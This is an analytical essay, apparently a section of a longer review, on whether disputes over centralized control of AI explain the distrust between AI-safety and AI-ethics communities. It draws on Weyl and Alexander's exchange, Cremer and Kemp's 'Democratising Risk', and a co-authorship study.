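In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts whose training in formal methods qualifies them to "optimize" society. He argues that any formal model has to leave things out and that people with similar backgrounds tend not to notice what is missing. The people affected by a policy often do notice, but the experts accept their views only as votes, prices or survey answers. Weyl points out that experts communicate with one another through papers and conversations, so they must know that a vote or a price can't convey everything.

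Weyl's worst example is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. Stalin's planners believed that nationalists were lying about the state of the harvest, so they punished people who warned of hunger, and fewer people gave warnings. Weyl proposes designing systems that outsiders can understand and criticise, even if this makes them less efficient. He calls this quality "legibility".

He ended by criticising four communities close to the rationalists, a movement that grew up around a blog by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One was his own field, mechanism design, which devises rules for auctions and other institutions. Another was effective altruism, which he found insular and dismissive of the humanities. He noted that a leading effective altruist organisation listed five top careers, two of them inside the movement and two in AI alignment.

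Only Weyl's criticism of alignment research is directly about centralization. He compared the alignment problem to asking how to make sure a brilliant dictator serves the public, a question most democrats would refuse, asking instead how to avoid having a dictator. Weyl wanted institutions that would stop any small group, or any few AIs, from holding vastly more power than everyone else. He didn't mention any plan for a single AI project. He objected to narrow groups of experts in general, and thought a powerful AI built by such a group would be an extreme case.

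### Alexander's answer

In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, Alexander (2021) replied that Weyl had combined at least five questions in the word "technocracy": whether a policy comes from a planner or evolves by itself, whether officials follow a fixed rule or use their judgment, whether power is autocratic or democratic, whether experts or the public have the last word, and whether planners consult the people they affect. Alexander thought the answers could differ from case to case. He listed policies that experts had imposed on an unwilling public with good results, including compulsory vaccination and the desegregation of American schools.

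He was most interested in fixed rules, which he defended as a protection against bias. An algorithm that divides a state into compact electoral districts may slightly favour one party, but much less than politicians would if they drew the districts themselves. Anyone can also inspect the algorithm. In one line of research, a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did, and doctors who were given the formula to supplement their judgment still usually did worse than the formula alone.

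Alexander also defended effective altruism's use of numbers. A few months before Covid, Weyl had included biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" dangers that preoccupied the movement. By then, Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, had spent almost $50 million preparing for such catastrophes.

Alexander declined to discuss the section on AI because he thought it was so much worse than the rest that it would be kinder to skip it. So the two men argued about experts, rules and charity, and hardly at all about who should control AI. Their views on rules wouldn't have settled that question anyway. For example, Vitalik Buterin's soft pause is a fixed rule of the kind Alexander likes, and it is meant to keep power dispersed.

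Others joined in on both sides. *On Scott contra Weyl* said Alexander's reply used bad examples and some strawmen. The forum post *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* argued that Weyl was himself a technocrat. He had helped write a Harvard plan for Covid, which the post rated far below Audrey Tang's response in Taiwan.

Alexander published Weyl's reply in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. Weyl admitted he had not studied the rationalists closely and said his essay criticized himself as much as them. He objected to people who treat their own way of reasoning as uniquely unbiased and won't justify themselves in anyone else's terms. He did not object to mechanisms, which he had spent his career designing. On desegregation, he replied that communities had campaigned for it for decades before any judge ordered it.

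Weyl also wrote that Tang had returned to Taiwan "repulsed by" the rationalist movement in Silicon Valley. Even if Weyl's account of her feelings is accurate, she agreed with many rationalists about the danger of AI, since she later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On AI, Weyl referred Alexander to an article and to a paper he was writing with Divya Siddarth. *How AI Fails Us*, which the two wrote with several others, appeared the same year.

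### What Weyl changed his mind about

In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, Weyl (2021) explained why he had attacked the rationalists so persistently. He regarded the technology industry, and Silicon Valley above all, as the world's greatest unaccountable concentration of power. He had treated the rationalists as its purest example, but now thought he had confused the two. Rationalists gather around blogs and meet-ups, while the industry depends on companies and venture capital, and many people in it care much more about getting rich than about ideas.

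He expected to keep disagreeing with the rationalists about Silicon Valley's power, but he saw them as possible allies in limiting the race to invest in AI. They worried about technology more than most of their neighbours did. He called the essay "more a confession and warning than an apology" and said his distaste for most rationalist writing had only grown.

Weyl's account partly supports the idea that centralization explains the distrust, because a fear of concentrated power was behind his hostility. But he says his concern about the industry had grown stronger by the time he regretted the attacks, while his view of how closely the rationalists were tied to it had changed. That tie seems to have been a crux for his distrust, in Duncan Sabien's sense of the word, and the right number of AI developers wasn't. This is one man's account of his own motives, so it is weak evidence about anyone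 else's.

### *Democratising Risk*

The critics in the other quarrel worked inside the safety camp. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper on the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They argued that one school of thought, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", dominated the field.

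The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value the chance for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think the best action is often the one with the best effects on the far future. Few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.

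They thought these values had affected how the danger was defined. Bostrom's definition would count a nuclear war that killed everyone as an existential catastrophe, but also a world that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology. Most people would probably not put the two in the same category.

Cremer and Kemp also criticised the field's methods. Bostrom had assumed a 1% chance that 10^54 people might live in the future. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^32 lives on average, far more than the number of people now alive. They objected that when the stakes are this large, a tiny and unreliable probability can justify almost anything. They also wanted researchers to study what makes societies vulnerable, as climate scientists do, instead of mostly listing hazards such as engineered viruses and AI.

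The objection to Bostrom's arithmetic is good, but much of the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on that arithmetic. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, the expected death toll is 800 million of the eight billion people alive today, without counting anyone unborn. Cremer and Kemp had heard this sort of reply and weren't satisfied, because they doubted the probability estimates.

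### Emergency powers and bans

Part of the paper is about centralized power. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by giving themselves emergency powers, which they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Earlier, the nuclear threat had led it to let the president alone order the use of weapons that could kill tens of millions. A threat of extinction could justify even greater powers.

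Critics of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* took it more seriously as a proposal than its defenders do. Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted its ideas in a TED talk. The critics also argued that the governments and large technology firms that would run a surveillance system were among those most likely to create the dangers it was supposed to detect.

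Instead, they proposed consulting ordinary people through surveys and citizens' assemblies before acting on experts' recommendations. They relied partly on Hélène Landemore's argument that large and varied groups make better decisions than a few wise people. She and Tang later proposed that a global assembly set the pace of AI development.

Cremer and Kemp also accused the field of dismissing bans and moratoria. They complained that *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk but recommended research on aligned AGI instead of delaying AGI. Yudkowsky and MIRI now want a ban, so part of the safety camp has moved towards its critics on this point. Cremer and Kemp didn't explain how to enforce a ban on AI without the kind of inspection they feared. They cited a 1976 treaty that seems to have ended military research on changing the weather, but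 governments would be much more tempted to run a hidden AI project.

### How the field received the paper

The paper's reception became a separate dispute. In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said they had shown successive drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. By her account, some reviewers gave careful feedback that improved the paper, while others, often senior, tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared it would offend the field's funders. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile response was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism.

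She asked the movement to change how it distributed its own power by breaking up its large funding bodies, making its funding decisions transparent, and protecting whistleblowers. This is a complaint about centralization, but it concerns power over a research field, which would remain concentrated even if there were five AI developers instead of one.

Several people with influence over funding answered in the comments. Will MacAskill said it pained him to hear what had happened and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A commenter who made funding decisions said the paper wouldn't count against Cremer, Kemp or their institutions. The head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for such work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

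These answers don't contradict Cremer, who had said she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Scholars may keep quiet for fear of a punishment that no funder intends. An anonymous commenter in the same thread believed that open disagreement would probably end any chance of a job or grant in the movement, which is more evidence of fear but not of retaliation.

Others criticised the paper itself. One commenter, Rubi, found it poorly argued and too broad. Rubi complained that it said the case for developing safer technologies first was unclear but never presented that case, and that it didn't discuss how a democracy could represent future generations. A reply on the paper's behalf said that it was meant to identify open questions, and that nobody expected the field's best-known works to answer every counterargument.

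Rubi also argued that if a wrong argument would do harm, funders had a responsibility to limit its reach. Several commenters objected strongly, and one called this responsibility "dictatorial". Rubi was speaking in general and said that nobody deserved to lose funding over the paper. But a critic who already suspected that a few donors controlled the field would hardly be reassured.

The paper did not disappear. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished it as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

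### Do views on centralization divide the camps?

The positions named here don't divide neatly between the two camps. Davidson and Hadshar belong to the safety camp but doubt the case for a single Western AGI project, while Buterin wants decentralized technology but would accept an emergency brake on most of the world's computing power. These people are prominent partly because their positions are unusual, so these exceptions don't show what most members of either camp believe.

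Buterin's polls and the ones Austin cites covered delaying or pausing AI, but not which camp respondents belonged to, so they can't show whether someone's view of centralization predicts their camp.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately two related groups work by comparing papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics, a field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability in present systems. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant ones. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords, and 609 used both.

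They then examined co-authorship and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both only if it treats people who work on both subjects differently, so the lower two are probably better guides. The separation was still larger than chance would produce. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

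Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few authors, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and still lay on 52.9% after the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, which has little to do with safety and ethics.

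The fields also overlap more than the headline suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both subjects. This may exaggerate the overlap, since one stray keyword was enough to count an author in this group, but it is hard to reconcile with two communities that refuse to work on each other's topics.

Even a perfect measure of co-authorship wouldn't measure distrust. Chemists rarely write papers with historians, but not because they suspect each other's motives. The ethics researchers in the sample are also a different group from the participatory camp, although the two share many complaints. Because the sample leaves out preprints, company reports and essays, it misses much of the argument over centralization.

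### What the accusations are about

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that each side makes in public. It uses "Ethics" and "Alignment" as names for two stereotypes and warns that real people don't fit them well. The catalogue is still useful here because it wasn't compiled to support any theory about centralization.

The Ethics camp accuses the Alignment camp of relying on weak evidence, being a homogeneous group with blind spots, and caring too little about people whom algorithms already harm. It also objects that the Alignment camp gets too much money and attention, and that its members have dismissed other researchers' work. Some critics trace the camp's whole outlook to eugenics. In return, the Alignment camp accuses the Ethics camp of dismissing the risk of catastrophe without sound arguments, using insults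 such as "pseudo-religious", and condemning people for ideas they don't hold.

Neither list has a main heading on how many organisations should build AI. Power appears often, but mostly as influence over grants, students, journalists and officials. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes a similar complaint by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, researchers connected with the institute Data & Society. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

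The open letter of March 2023 is a good test because it was a prominent proposal for restraint. The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed. According to Bristow and colleagues, the researchers who objected said that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and too little on the harm the industry was already causing. The safety camp's proposal did provoke distrust, but the critics' main complaint wasn't that a pause would give somebody too much control.

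### The case AlgorithmWatch makes

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, has set out its objections in a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they criticise longtermists and effective altruists for treating superintelligence as inevitable and for presenting guesses about the future with false precision. They think the resulting calculations look neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which are hard to count.

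Müller and Spielkamp also report that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement provided access that a group worried about algorithmic discrimination might reasonably envy, but it isn't evidence that the fellow changed Heinrich's mind.

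Critics in the participatory camp say that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. That is a fair point about companies that pay for alignment research while building more powerful systems. But it doesn't fit MIRI's proposal, which would forbid the frontier companies' most important future product.

Müller and Spielkamp come close to naming the crux of their disagreement with longtermists. They write that the two outlooks will stay "structurally at odds" until longtermists abandon methods that give overwhelming weight to unlikely extinctions. Taken literally, this means that a change of method might reconcile the two outlooks, but withdrawing every plan for a single AI project would not. Müller and Spielkamp also care about imbalances of power and want communities to take part in decisions, but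 here they put the dispute about method first.

Some people in the safety camp already meet that condition, at least in part. Joe Carlsmith's calculation about pauses, for instance, doesn't require giving future people overwhelming weight. Many forecasters in the camp also don't consider catastrophe unlikely, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast future. The argument then returns to whether their forecasts are credible.

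### Rival explanations

Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control is arguably one of the root differences. Alignment researchers generally think somebody will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is very improbable for the foreseeable future. This explains the quarrel over the 2023 letter well, but it doesn't fit Tang, or Cremer and Kemp, who studied extinction professionally.

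Their suggestion also helps explain how a disagreement about centralization might turn into distrust. Suppose two observers both think there is a 20% chance that a group secretly wants power, and the group then asks for control over AI. Both expect a power-seeking group to ask for this 90% of the time. The observer who finds the danger from AI credible expects an honest group to ask 60% of the time, and now puts the chance of a hidden motive at 27%. The observer who thinks the danger is baseless expects an honest group to ask only 10% of the time, and now puts the chance of a hidden motive at 69%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one person can see a proposal as a mistake while another sees it as a secret attempt to gain power.

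Differences in values could also explain the distrust. People who give priority to the worst off will want to address current discrimination, while people who count future generations equally may put preventing extinction first. If money and attention are limited, the two sides have to compete for them. Competition for grants could produce resentment even if everyone agreed about how many companies should build AI, though some on the Alignment side deny that the competition is serious.

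The groups also see technology differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares MIRI with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI describes an AI that becomes the main agent of discovery and leaves people behind. Andreessen treats technology as the engine of progress, and DAIR treats it as political and dependent on its setting. A DAIR researcher may therefore suspect that MIRI is drawing attention away from the people who build and own AI, even though both organizations reject Andreessen's optimism.

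Technocratic style is the best explanation for the distrust in Weyl's first essay. He complained about how rationalists think and whom they listen to, and he applied the same criticism to auction designers, who had no plans to control AI. Technocratic style explains less about Cremer and Kemp, who wanted the field to be more scientific in some respects and borrowed methods from climate research.

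Money and social ties appear in nearly every dispute. Crary (2026) traces effective altruism to discussions of AI and argues that its skill at raising money came from those connections. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name, and Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. But people can share friends and funders and still disagree. Buterin's money has also crossed between the camps. Cremer and Kemp note that he supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute.

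Disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive probably affects people's choice of policy more than their trust in each other. Someone who expects it in three years will doubt that citizens' assemblies can act soon enough, while someone who expects it in fifty won't see why a government needs emergency powers now. They could still think each other honest. Müller and Spielkamp come closer to distrust because they believe that predictions of imminent superintelligence serve the companies making them.

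On this evidence, disagreement over who should control AI explains some of the distrust, but probably not most of it. It was secondary in Weyl's quarrel with the rationalists, one important issue among several in *Democratising Risk*, and nearly absent from the objections to the 2023 letter. The broader claim that the distrust is about power of every kind, including power over grants, careers and public attention, fits much better. But the remedies differ, because changing how many companies build AI wouldn't resolve a complaint about who funds the research.

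Most of this evidence is still anecdotal. It comes from essays by people who chose to write publicly and are likely to be angrier than their colleagues. It is also better evidence of why critics distrust the safety camp than of why the safety camp distrusts its critics.

### What a good study would measure

A better study would recruit ordinary members of both camps and treat AI ethics researchers as a separate group. Participants would say separately whether they think the other side is competent, honest and well-meaning, because someone can doubt one of these without doubting the others. They would also answer questions about each kind of centralization, the chance of catastrophe, timelines, moral priorities and sources of funding, to test which answers best predict distrust. Surveying the same people again after a major new proposal would show whether trust falls in response.

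Cremer's account suggests another study, which would separate actual retaliation from the fear of it. Researchers could compare the grants and jobs of people who published criticism of effective altruism with those of similar people who didn't. They could also use an anonymous survey to find out how many had kept criticism to themselves, and why.

An experiment could test more directly how much centralization contributes to the distrust. Participants would read about the same AI project, but the description would vary at random whether one organisation or five will build AGI, and whether the sponsor is a group linked to effective altruism or a citizens' assembly. If trust among participatory readers rose by 5 points out of 100 when one builder became five, and by 30 when the citizens' assembly replaced the effective altruist group, they would be reacting mainly to the people involved. If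 the figures were reversed, centralization would explain much more of their distrust than the quarrels so far suggest.
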